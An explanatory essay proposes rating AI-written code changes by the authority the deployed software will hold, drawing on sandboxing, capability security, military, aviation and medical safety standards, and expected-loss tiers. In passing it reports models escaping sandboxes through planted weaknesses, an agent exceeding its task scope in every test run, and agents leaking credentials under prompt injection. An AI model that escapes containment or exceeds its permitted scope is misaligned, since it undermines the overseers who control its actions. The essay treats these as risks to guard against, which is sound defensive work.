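# Rating AI-written code by the authority the finished software will hold

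## Why the place where code is written does not set its risk

Rating code by its authority is a proposed way to decide how much of software development people can hand over to AI systems. For each change to a program, a team works out what the software will be able to do once it runs for real users, and uses that to decide how closely a human must supervise the AI system making the change. Much current practice starts instead from what the AI system can access while it works. The two approaches can rank the same two tasks in opposite order.

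### Coding agents and their sandboxes

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a program's files, runs commands and proposes changes over many steps. Earlier tools suggested the next line and waited for a programmer to accept it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete at level 0 to agents that start maintenance work on their own at level 5. The moves to levels 3 and 4 matter most for security. At level 3 the agent begins to run commands itself, so a mistake can damage the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4 the human stops approving individual actions and sees only the outcome, such as a finished change or a deployed application, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

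An agent that runs commands unattended needs limits, usually a sandbox, which is a restricted environment with little or no access to outside files, networks and credentials. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is typical. According to *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine has no network access by default and can write only inside the active workspace, roughly the project's folder. The cloud version has a setup phase that may use the network and secret keys to install what the project needs. The secrets are removed before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows network access.

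OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Inside the boundary, the agent works without interruption. Even the optional automatic reviewer examines only requests that already need approval, such as a blocked network connection. This arrangement is reasonable because, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out, people who must approve every action get used to clicking yes. But it also means that an agent can rewrite a login check in its workspace without triggering an approval request.

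Sandboxes are imperfect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on. One describes a benchmark in which capable models escaped by finding and exploiting deliberately planted weaknesses. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, entrants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in all three coding agents on the target list. Stronger sandboxes would fix such failures, but they would not fix a bad login check in the code an agent writes. NVIDIA's guidance excludes the risks of inaccurate or manipulated output and treats them as the user's responsibility.

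### From proposal to production

Code normally leaves the sandbox through a pull request, a page that shows which lines the agent added to or removed from its copy of the codebase. Automated tests run, and a human or machine reviewer may comment, before someone with permission merges the change into the main copy. An automated process called a CI/CD pipeline then builds the code into a runnable program, tests it and installs it on the company's servers. There, the agent's code runs with credentials the agent never saw, such as a database password and a key for the email service.

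Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, calls pipelines a form of privilege amplification. An agent in a sandboxed container can write a script, and a workflow it triggers can run that script with production credentials. Goel also tested a small agent with a pipeline tool, in a scenario about scripts that leak secrets. Without safeguards, the agent went beyond the scope of its task in all ten runs. Because the scenario was built to expose the problem and there were only ten runs, the test shows that the problem can occur but is weak evidence of how often it does. Still, privilege amplification can happen without an exotic attack, in a pipeline that works as its designers intended.

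### Forty lines and a help page

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a password-reset handler, the part of a website that lets people back in when they have forgotten their password. The agent has no network access and no credentials. It writes 40 lines of code. When a visitor enters an email address, the code generates a long random token, stores it with an expiry time, and emails the account's owner a link containing it. When somebody opens the link, the code compares its token with the stored one and, if they match, accepts a new password.

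The agent can't harm customers from inside the sandbox, because it can't reach a customer database and has no connection through which to leak one. Once the company deploys the handler, though, those 40 lines control entry to every account on the site, since anyone who passes their checks gets in without knowing the old password.

Each step of that routine has failed in a real product. In GitLab, a platform where software teams store and review code, a specially formatted request could make the system send the reset email to an unverified address, as SC Media's *GitLab vulnerability risks account takeover via simple password reset* reported. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in GitLab Products* (2024), a government alert, listed the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10 and warned that accounts without a second login factor were especially exposed. The publishing software Known failed to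 keep the token secret. GCVE's *Known affected by Account Takeover via Password Reset Token Leakage* (2026) records that the reset page carried the token in a hidden field, so an attacker needed only the victim's email address. In August 2026, the check itself failed in Keycloak, a login server on which other applications depend. The Hacker News' *Critical Keycloak Password Reset Flaw* (2026) describes how attackers could skip the emailed token and reset any user's password.

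GCVE's *Weak Password Recovery Mechanism for Forgotten Password* lists 464 known vulnerabilities under the weak password recovery entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software flaw. The count shows that the mistake is familiar, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many password-reset handlers exist.

A second agent might have access to the open internet, cloud credentials and the command that deploys the site, and be asked to correct a paragraph on a help page. It could do great damage while it works, for instance if a malicious instruction hidden in a web page led it to send the credentials to a stranger. But as long as its change contains only text, the worst the change can do after deployment is misinform a reader.

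Sorting these two jobs by the agent's access puts them in the wrong order for anyone worried about the finished software. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind, with a read-only tier, a tier for editing and testing inside a sandbox, and a full-access tier for network use, credentials and deployment commands. The password-reset agent lands in the middle tier and the help-page agent in the top one. The scheme is sound for its purpose of containing the agent. OpenAI (2026) follows similar logic in its own use of Codex, letting everyday low-risk actions run freely and stopping higher-risk ones for review. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats reading code and running tests as low-stakes and triggering a deployment as high-stakes. All three assess the agent's actions, and editing a file in the workspace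 is a mild action whichever file it is.

### Action with a delay

So the harm an agent causes while working needs to be treated separately from the harm its code causes afterwards. A sandbox can limit the first but not the second, which happens on another machine, at another time, with other credentials. The test suite *V³AST-Bench* (2026) already separates the two. Its nine types of unsafe behaviour include running untrusted code and, as a separate type, delivering code with a concrete security risk into a path that leads to later execution.

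An agent that writes code is acting with a delay, because it decides now what a server will do when a certain request arrives months later. Some systems use this delay deliberately. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents a design in which an agent with no network access or credentials writes a program, and a separate process later runs that program against a live website with the credentials it needs. This separation keeps hostile text on the website from influencing the program while the agent writes it, but it does not protect against the agent writing the wrong program.

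The delay before deployment gives people time to check the code. When an agent is about to delete a database, a supervisor has to judge the command on the spot. While a reset handler waits in a pull request, several people can read it, tools can analyse it, and a tester can attack it in a copy of the site that holds no real accounts. Deployment systems can also roll back to an earlier version, although restoring the old code does not recover a stolen account.

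The delay can also mean losing the agent's context, including the files it read, the alternatives it rejected and the assumptions it made. NVIDIA recommends sandboxes that last for a single task, so that secrets and leftover code do not pile up, but the working state disappears with them. Logs can preserve part of it. Codex can export a record of prompts, approvals and tool results, but the export is off by default, and when a user turns it on, it redacts the text of prompts unless the user changes that setting too. An engineer who investigates a break-in months later may have little more than the 40 lines of code.

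An approval prompt also gets a person's attention just before something happens. No prompt appears when an attacker sends a harmful request to a deployed handler, and the site keeps working normally for everyone else. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued half a century ago, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that errors which open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use because normal users do not try improper paths. GitLab introduced its flaw on 1 May 2023 with a new option to reset a password through a second email address, and published the fix on 11 January 2024, more than eight months later.

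A team also cannot rely on the agent's own caution. Rashidi cites an older benchmark, RedCode, which tested 19 language models on more than 4,000 cases and found that agents were more likely to refuse risky operations on the computer than to reject subtly buggy code. Today's models are much stronger, so the size of that difference is out of date. The direction is still plausible, since a missing comparison in a reset handler is harder to recognize as dangerous than a command to wipe a disk.

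### Permission, authority and least privilege

Rating code by what it will be able to do requires a precise definition of "able". The computer scientist Mark Miller supplied one in his work on capability security, an approach in which a program can act only on things it has been given a reference to. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority, which everyday speech treats as the same. A permission is an operation that a program may perform directly on something it can reach. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, either through its own permissions or through other programs it is allowed to interact with.

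Their illustration uses two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, even though no permission in the system mentions both him and the file. His authority depends on both how the system arranges permissions (Alice may read the file and talk to Bob) and how Alice behaves. An inspector who looks only at permissions can therefore conclude only that Bob can never obtain something or that he might. A more precise answer requires knowing what the programs in between actually do. Miller's definitions were informal, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal ones for a small programming language.

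The reset handler's authority is much broader than its permissions. It is permitted only to store and read tokens, overwrite a stored password and send an email. Its authority includes whatever any account holder can do on the site, and whatever the administrators can do if they log in through the same page. Miller and Shapiro add that permission depends on the level at which the system is described, while authority stays the same. At the database level the handler has permission to write to one column, and at the operating system level it has permission to use a network connection, but at both levels it can let a stranger into an account. This is a strong reason to base a risk rating on authority, but authority also depends on behaviour, which is an equally strong reason to expect that it will be hard to measure.

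Security engineers limit such power with a standard rule that Saltzer and Schroeder named least privilege. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether the rule means least permission or least authority, and consider the difference enormous. They compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, *cp*, receives two file names, so it must run with access to every file the user might name. The second, *cat*, can receive two files that are already open and needs no other access. Both commands produce the same copy, so the authority a program needs depends partly on its design.

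A sandbox applies least privilege to the agent. The password-reset agent fully complies, with no network access and no keys, but to do its job, the code it writes must still be able to replace any customer's password.

### Direct, inherited and granted authority

Code can get its authority in several ways, and a reader who checks for only one will miss the others. The names here are descriptive labels more than established terms.

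Direct authority comes from the code's own permissions. A refund function that holds a key to the payment provider can send money, and a reviewer can see this by reading the function.

Code inherits authority from the programs that include or call it. Miller and Shapiro's example is Solitaire, which needs only a window, mouse clicks and perhaps a saved game, yet on an ordinary computer runs with all the player's authority and could read their email. More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Account Takeover Flaw Hits TranslatePress Plugin Used on 400K WordPress Sites*, reported a flaw in a translation plugin that exposed administrators' password-reset links and let outsiders take over sites. Although the plugin's job is to translate text, it runs inside a program that also handles administrators' logins.

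Granted authority is the authority a change gives to others, for example by defining a role, an access rule or a login check. The reset handler belongs mainly in this category because its output is somebody's access to an account. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why granted authority is hard to trace. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one must check whether he may read it now, whether he can change the list of people who may, whether he can change who controls that list, and so on up. A one-line edit anywhere along that chain can therefore matter more than a thousand lines of ordinary code.

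### The proposal

The proposal is to assign each code change to a tier based on the authority that the deployed software will hold by any of these routes. The tier would determine how much an agent may do without a human. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) outlines a similar scheme for regulated industries, in which a bank puts a change to its credit-approval threshold in tier 1 and a new field in an internal log in tier 3. Other schemes, such as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), classify the coding assistant instead of the change.

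People need to decide which coding work they can leave to an agent. If they judge by the sandbox alone, the reset handler qualifies, which is hard to accept. If they judge by authority, the help page easily qualifies, provided that someone separately contains the agent editing it, but the reset handler does not qualify on the same terms. This does not rule out having an agent write one. Authority measures how much harm a flaw could do, not whether there is one, and a correct reset handler has the same authority as a broken one. A high tier therefore justifies only a demand for stronger reasons to believe the code is right, which might come from an engineer who reads 40 lines or from checks that involve no human.

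## Safety and security standards that rate software by what it controls

Engineers who build weapons, aircraft and medical devices have long decided how carefully to develop software based on what it will control. Their standards predate coding agents and apply regardless of who writes the software. Newer security rules in the US and the EU do something similar for products that manage logins and privileges. These standards and rules are the closest available evidence of how the proposal would work in practice.

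### Severity and control in MIL-STD-882E

The most explicit scheme is in *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for finding out how a system could hurt people and reducing the chance that it does. The series dates from 1969 and this edition from 2012. The Air Force's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the edition as active, with an amendment from September 2023. The amendment mainly added the protection of civilians, and *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) does not include the software tables among the changes it describes. A replacement may come, since DeLuca reported in 2024 that reviewers had identified 62 gaps, but the Department of the Air Force (2026) still referred to edition E in a safety instruction dated 1 May 2026.

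For most hazards, the standard combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, cause significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could partially disable someone for life, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Likelihood runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means a probability of less than one in a million.

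Software does not fit the second half of this method. Engineers can estimate how often a bolt will break from the records of thousands of similar bolts. Most programs do one particular job in one particular system, so the standard concludes that their chance of failure "cannot be based on historical data". Some analysts respond by assuming the worst. Smith, in a 2018 presentation, described the common practice of setting the probability of a software failure to 1 when calculating the chance of an accident. MIL-STD-882E replaces likelihood with the degree of control that the software has, which it divides into five categories:

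1. Autonomous software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect a mistake and intervene before the accident.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. The category includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues a command that a person or another system must complete, and independent backups cover each hazard. Software that informs critical decisions belongs here too if it has several such backups.
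4. Influential software gives an operator safety-related information, but no accident follows if the operator does nothing.
5. Software with no safety impact neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies or carries safety information.

Combining these categories with the four grades of severity gives each software function a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
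|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the minimum work. At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, the architecture, the detailed design and the code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the detailed design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers have confirmed the rating.

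So only three of the twenty combinations require anyone to analyse the code itself for safety. For the other seventeen, a team can meet the minimum by studying what the software is supposed to do and testing whether it does it. This is relevant to deciding which AI-written code a person should read, but it is only a minimum, and an appendix suggests code reviews among many other possible tasks. *MIL-STD-882E* leaves much of the detail to each project. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the MIL-STD-882 series for offering little guidance on which safeguards suit which level of risk.

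A low index number means that the software should get more analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable. If the team leaves the index 1 tasks unfinished, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, even if nobody has found a bug. The program manager then has to choose between paying for the work and preparing a formal case for accepting a high risk. The same default would suit AI-written code, because a team may be tempted to rely on an agent's good record on other tasks instead of checking its work on this one.

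### A valve and its display

Suppose software controls a fuel valve on a rocket test stand, and opening the valve at the wrong moment could kill a technician, which makes the severity catastrophic. If nothing else can stop the fuel in time, the controller is in category 1 and gets index 1, so somebody must analyse its code.

Engineers could add an independent pressure switch that cuts off the fuel in time to prevent an accident. That would move the controller to category 2, but its index would stay at 1, because the matrix doesn't lower the index for a single chance to intervene when someone could die. To reach index 2, the engineers would have to provide redundant, independent protection against every hazard and require a person or another system to complete each command.

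A second program shows on a screen whether the valve is open. The same code could get three different ratings, depending on how people use the display. If an operator must hit the emergency stop as soon as the screen shows an open valve, the display is in category 2 and gets index 1, the same as the controller, although a reviewer looking only at its permissions would probably consider it harmless because it moves nothing. If an automatic shutdown handles the emergency and the operator uses the screen only to plan the next test, the display is in category 4 and gets index 3. If the display is on a monitor in the visitors' lobby, where nobody relies on it, it gets index 5.

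The example supports Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority, since the display matters because of how a person responds to it. It also suggests improving the proposal by keeping severity separate from the chance to intervene, as the matrix does. A tier based only on the worst thing a program can bring about would treat the valve controller the same with and without its backups, while the matrix gives engineers a reason to build them.

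### Aircraft and medical devices

Civil aviation uses the software standard DO-178C, which has five levels. A safety assessment of the aircraft system sets the level according to how severe the consequences of a failure would be. DASA, Australia's defence aviation authority, ties the level to the software's "worst credible failure condition". The level determines which objectives the developer must show evidence of meeting. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 69 for level B (hazardous), 62 for level C (major), 26 for level D (minor) and none for level E (no effect on safety).

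The largest step, 36 objectives, is between levels C and D. The count is a crude measure because some objectives take far more work than others, but the step is consistent with the US regulator's guidance on the standard. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) leaves source code out of the official design record for level D software. The FAA accepts DO-178C as a way to show compliance and doesn't require it, but a developer who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. EASA, the European regulator, has harmonised its guidance with the FAA's, as *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* explains.

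Medical device makers follow IEC 62304, which sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Guide*, a failure of class A software causes no injury or poses only a minimal, acceptable risk. A class B failure could cause a non-serious injury, and a class C failure could cause a serious injury or death. Higher classes require more review and testing.

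A second edition would reduce the three classes to two. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) says that level I would essentially replace class A, while level II would cover B and C. As of 22 October 2026 this was still a draft, and IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) warns that manufacturers cannot use it in place of the published edition when claiming conformity. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reports a discussion in the German standards committee about letting manufacturers restore classes B and C through their own development plans.

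There is a tradeoff here between simplicity and precision, and a team setting tiers for AI-written code will face it too. With two tiers, people will argue less about where a change belongs, but a flaw that could cause a bruise would require the same minimum work as one that could stop a heart. That minimum must be either too much for the minor flaw or too little for the more serious one.

A rating can also include factors other than harm. NASA classifies its software partly by how critical it is and how much humans depend on the system, but also by its complexity and the size of the agency's investment. This mix may be sensible for protecting a space mission, but it would make the rating less useful for deciding what an agent may do alone. A program's cost doesn't determine how much harm it can do, and even a cheap program can guard every account on a website.

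### From injury to privilege

The password-reset handler from the earlier example shows why a software company can't adopt the military's matrix unchanged. Stolen accounts could easily cost more than $10 million, which would make the severity catastrophic. But the control categories concern dangerous hardware, and the handler controls none. Read literally, they put the handler in category 5, which gives it an index of 5 and requires no safety work.

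Security rules fill this gap by replacing physical control with privilege. In May 2021 a US executive order on cybersecurity directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define "critical software". The order, which NIST quotes, required the definition to reflect the "level of privilege or access" that software needs to function. The resulting definition has five attributes, and one is enough:

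- The software runs with elevated privilege or manages privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources.
- It controls access to data or to operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment.
- It performs a function critical to trust.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

Software also counts as critical if it directly depends on a component with one of these attributes. FCW's *NIST defines 'critical software' under the cyber EO* (2021) lists identity management, operating systems, containers and data backup as examples of critical software. Backup software must be able to read everything it protects. The definition covers all forms of software, including cloud services, but NIST recommended that agencies start with standalone programs installed on their own premises.

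The EU has gone further and put its classes into law with the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which regulates the security of hardware and software products sold there. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024 but will not apply in full until 11 December 2027, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, but most of the requirements for how they build products do not apply yet.

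The Act divides products into default, important and critical tiers. Makers of default products can often assess their own compliance, while products in the higher tiers face stricter assessment or mandatory certification by an outside body. The European Commission's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) lists identity management systems and software for managing privileged access first among important products. The critical products in the Commission's *Annex II Critical Products with Digital Elements* (2025) include hardware devices with security boxes, which store sensitive data or perform cryptographic operations.

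The EU and US schemes differ in how they classify products that contain a powerful component. Under the Act, a product's core functionality determines its category, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392*. An entire web shop counts as critical under the US definition if it has a built-in login module, because the module controls access to data. The EU rules do not place the same shop in the identity management category, because its core function is selling goods.

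The EU approach puts fewer products in the higher tiers, which matters because products in those tiers may need an outside audit. The US approach is safer for rating code changes, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in the shop's login module even though the shop's main purpose is selling shoes. However, neither scheme is detailed enough, because each gives the shop a single rating that would cover both its reset handler and its help page.

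### Official guidance on AI-written code

The US Department of War (also called the Department of Defense) now applies a similar principle directly to coding agents in its guidance *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*. The guidance defines six levels of autonomy, and a team must explicitly choose one for each task. At level 0 the AI only gives advice. At level 2 it proposes a change for a human to apply, at level 3 it may run commands in a restricted environment, and at level 4 it may open a pull request but not merge it. Level 5, merging or deploying without a human, requires executive authorisation, and the department advises most teams against it.

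The guidance also covers teams that develop software in one environment and deploy it in another. The department grades its computing environments by impact level, which depends largely on how sensitive their data is. A team that writes code at level 2 and deploys it at level 5 must meet the level 5 rules from the start. The rules depend on where the code will run, which is the principle behind rating by authority. Teams working above impact level 2 should limit AI to advising or drafting until they have established and tested their controls.

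Impact levels describe environments, so they can't by themselves distinguish a dangerous function from a harmless one in the same system. A targeting calculation and a page of help text may both be hosted at level 5. The department's older safety standard could distinguish them, because it assigns a criticality index to each function. A team could use the impact level to decide how to protect the code and its data, and the criticality index to decide how much evidence it needs for a change before merging it.

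Aviation guidance is less useful on this point, but one of its rules would complicate the use of coding agents. The FAA lets companies keep using development processes from DO-178C's predecessor for new software, provided that they have not significantly changed their processes or development environment. A company that replaced some of its programmers with an agent would struggle to argue that it met this condition. The FAA also requires developers who introduce new software tools to determine whether those tools need formal qualification, which would presumably apply to coding agents too.

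In medicine, the draft second edition of IEC 62304 would add guidance on AI and cover all health software. Separately, RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for predetermined change control plans, which are for products that keep changing after approval. In these plans, a manufacturer describes certain future changes and how it will test them, so that the regulator can approve them in advance.

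None of these schemes requires knowing how often AI agents make mistakes in controller code, which is useful because public measurements are much scarcer for industrial controllers than for web applications. A good benchmark score could help a team decide how much to trust a particular agent, but the valve controller would stay at index 1 because the technician's exposure and the number of backups don't depend on who wrote the program.

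### Planned systems and constant changes

One objection to borrowing from these standards is that they were developed for systems that engineers design in advance and certify over years. An agent may submit dozens of small changes a day to a program that never reaches a final form.

The objection is partly wrong about the standards. *MIL-STD-882E* recommends that engineers identify each safety-significant function, give it an index and record which module of code implements it. A team can then look up the indices of the functions an agent's change touches, which gives them a starting point for assigning a tier to the change itself. The standard also requires defense programs to watch for new hazards throughout a system's life, and an optional task applies the whole safety process to every engineering change proposal. Similarly, before modifying approved aviation software, a developer does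 a change impact analysis to establish how far the change reaches and what the team must verify again.

Aviation also has a rule for reused code. Software approved under an older scheme keeps its old level, and the FAA publishes a table showing which modern levels that satisfies. Software developed to the old level 2, for example, is acceptable at modern levels B, C and D but not at level A. To use it in a level A system, the developer must upgrade the development work behind it. Ordinary software teams need a similar rule, because a small text-handling function that an agent wrote for a help page may later become part of the login system, where it has authority that nobody considered when they approved it.

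The objection is stronger on cost. A change impact analysis takes engineering work and produces a written result for the regulator, and a company could not afford one for each of an agent's pull requests. Doing the analyses badly would be worse than admitting that nobody had done them. The Department of War's guidance warns that when reviewers can't keep up with the volume of AI output, keeping a human in the loop becomes "compliance theater". If ratings are to keep pace with agents, software will have to produce most of them. Predetermined change plans suggest that reviewers could also save effort by approving a well-defined kind of change once, along with its tests, instead of deliberating over each instance.

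A map from functions to code can also go out of date when a change to one function alters the rating of another, which is easy to miss. Suppose the test stand's automatic shutdown cuts off the fuel within 200 milliseconds, and an agent tidying up its settings changes the limit to two seconds. The shutdown may now act too late to protect anyone. The display from the earlier example was in category 4 because the shutdown made the operator's reaction unnecessary. It now moves to category 2, and its index rises from 3 to 1, although nobody has edited its code. A reviewer who looked up the changed files in the map would find the shutdown but not the display, whose existing tests are no longer sufficient.

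### Independent safeguards and a common author

Safety standards mostly assume that software goes wrong by accident. The categories in *MIL-STD-882E* concern what happens when software "fails, malfunctions, or degrades". An appendix rates a defect by how many independent safeguards remain to stop it from causing a catastrophic accident. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

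If three safeguards each fail once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million times. That calculation no longer holds when an attacker looks for an input that gets past all three. A hostile author could do worse by weakening the safeguards in the code itself.

Coding agents can make this calculation wrong even when nobody is hostile. If one agent writes the valve controller and all three safeguards, it may build the same mistake into all four programs and the tests it writes for them, such as the assumption that the position sensor reads zero when the valve is closed. The programs would then fail together about as often as any one of them fails, so the real figure could be closer to one in a hundred. A team that wants credit for independent safeguards would therefore need to know who or what wrote each one, and from which description of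 the valve.

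## How a tier is assigned to a code change

Safety standards rate functions that engineers have described in advance, but a coding agent submits a pull request, so a team needs a rule for assigning it a tier. Under one such rule, the team lists the kinds of authority the change carries, estimates how much harm a flaw in each could do, and gives the whole change the tier of the kind where a flaw could do the most harm. Few published rules take exactly this form, but most contain parts of it.

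### Six kinds of authority

Most of the serious harm that deployed software can do comes from six kinds of authority:

- Reading secrets, such as passwords, keys and private records.
- Deciding identity or access, as the password-reset handler does.
- Moving money through charges, refunds or payouts.
- Creating infrastructure, including servers, storage and networks.
- Deploying software, which lets code put other programs into production.
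- Moving machinery, such as the fuel valve on the test stand.

A change can hold any of these kinds of authority directly, inherit it from the program around it, or grant it to somebody else. For example, one line in an access-role file, which lists what each type of user may do, can let a support worker issue refunds. The file therefore belongs under money as well as access, even though it moves no money itself.

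The list is debatable. A post on reviewing AI-written code published by the IET (the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body) also includes data deletion, which arguably deserves its own entry because a script can delete a customer table without reading secrets or moving money. Software companies' published lists omit machinery, probably because those companies mostly make web software.

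### Reach, reversal and notice

Two changes with the same kind of authority can differ greatly in what they put at risk. For example, one refund function may have a $50 limit and another no limit. Three modifiers capture most of the difference: how many people or systems the change reaches, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how soon someone would notice it.

Reach is the easiest factor to automate, but it is also easy to get wrong. *Assay* (2026), a design for tracking the evidence behind AI-written code, gives each module a risk score from 0 to 1. Half the score reflects how often engineers changed the module in the past 90 days, capped at 20 changes, and the other half reflects how many other modules depend on it, capped at ten. A password-reset handler with two recent changes and one dependent module would score 0.1, while a date-formatting function with 20 recent changes and ten dependents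 would score 1. The reset handler's score is too low because the formula measures how far a fault could spread through the code, not how many customers it could affect.

The incident-management company Rootly requires every pull request to explain how to undo the change safely, including any repairs to data, according to InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026). PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a five-step impact scale that combines how far a change reaches with how easily it can be undone. PagerDuty pairs this scale with ten categories of work, from documentation to database restructuring, so each change falls into one of 50 groups.

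Teams leave out the notice modifier more often than any other, although flaws in access checks rarely show up in normal use. According to the IET post, reviewers should ask who would notice a failure and how quickly the team could recover. At Ona, which sells automated code review, a person always reviews changes to audit logs or monitoring (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). A log has little authority of its own, but weakening it can hide flaws elsewhere.

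Teams can improve all three modifiers by deploying a feature switched off. Rootly does this with every significant feature, then turns it on for its own staff, a few customers, a tenth of customers and finally everyone. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* classifies switched-off features as low risk. That is reasonable when the code is merged, but the code gains its authority only when somebody turns the feature on, so the one-word change that turns it on should get the tier the code would otherwise have had.

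### The expected-loss formula

Like the method in *MIL-STD-882E* for ordinary hazards, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* combines severity with likelihood, but it splits likelihood into the chance that an event occurs and the chance that it then causes harm. The guide prescribes no arithmetic for combining them, but the simplest method for a code change is to multiply:

expected loss = chance of a flaw × chance that the flaw is triggered × loss if it is triggered

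Both chances need a time period, such as the first year after deployment. The chance of triggering is conditional on the flaw existing. For an accidental failure, it depends on how often the circumstances that trigger the flaw arise. Attackers create those circumstances deliberately, so a team should set the chance of triggering close to 100% for a login page on the open internet. The modifiers mostly affect the loss, which grows with the number of people exposed and the time before anyone intervenes.

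The tier should depend on the potential loss, not the chance of a flaw, just as the valve controller stays at index 1 no matter who writes it. A team that put a change in a lower tier because it trusted the agent would also drop some of the checks that could show the trust was misplaced.

The chance of a flaw still helps decide how much evidence a change needs. A company can calculate the highest chance of a flaw it can tolerate by dividing the expected loss it will accept by the other two terms.

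### Four changes to an online shop

Suppose an agent proposes four changes to an online shop, each with a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. The company will accept an expected loss of $100 per change. These figures are invented.

One code change edits a page's style to recolour some buttons. A mistake in it could make the checkout button invisible, but someone would fix that within the hour. Another edits a query to add a column to a weekly sales report. A mistake there could show customers' private details to staff who have no reason to see them.

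The payment refund code sends money back to customers. The IET describes how a similar function can fail. A payment provider completes a request, but the shop's server times out before the confirmation arrives. The server sends the request again, and the money moves twice. A test that simulates an ordinary failed request would pass, because the flaw appears only when the first request has succeeded.

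The change to the access-role file is one line, meant to let support staff read orders. A mistake in it could let them read the whole customer database. The mistake is less likely to cause harm because someone would have to misuse or steal a support account, but nobody can recall the data once it has been copied.

| Change | Main authority | Chance of trigger | Loss | Expected loss | Highest tolerable chance of a flaw | Tier |
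|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page style | None of the six | 100% | $200 | $4 | 1 in 2 | Low |
| Report query | Reading secrets | 50% | $20,000 | $200 | 1 in 100 | Medium |
| Payment refund | Moving money | 50% | $400,000 | $4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | High |
| Access-role file | Deciding access | 25% | $8 million | $40,000 | 1 in 20,000 | High |

At a 2% chance of a flaw, only the page style stays within the $100 limit. The company would need stronger evidence for the other three, and much stronger evidence for the role file than for the query.

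Real estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error that large could make the refund look as risky as the role file, but it couldn't make the page style look riskier than either. The method can therefore sort changes into a few broad tiers, even though its dollar figures are unreliable.

Engineers can also lower a tier by limiting the loss a flaw could cause. If the payment provider refuses refunds above $50, stops issuing them after $1,000 in a day and alerts the finance team, the refund code could reasonably move to medium. The limits must be somewhere the agent's change can't alter, or the same flaw could remove them.

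### The highest authority, not the average

If the agent puts all four changes in one pull request, and low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the average is 2.25, which rounds to medium. Adding 20 more harmless style changes would lower the average to about 1.2, or low, even though the role file would be just as dangerous as before.

Averaging the tiers doesn't work because expected losses add up. The four changes have a total expected loss of $44,204, and the role file accounts for about 90% of it. Twenty more style changes would add only $80. When the parts of a change differ this much, the total is close to the largest part, so the highest tier among the parts is a good approximation for the whole change.

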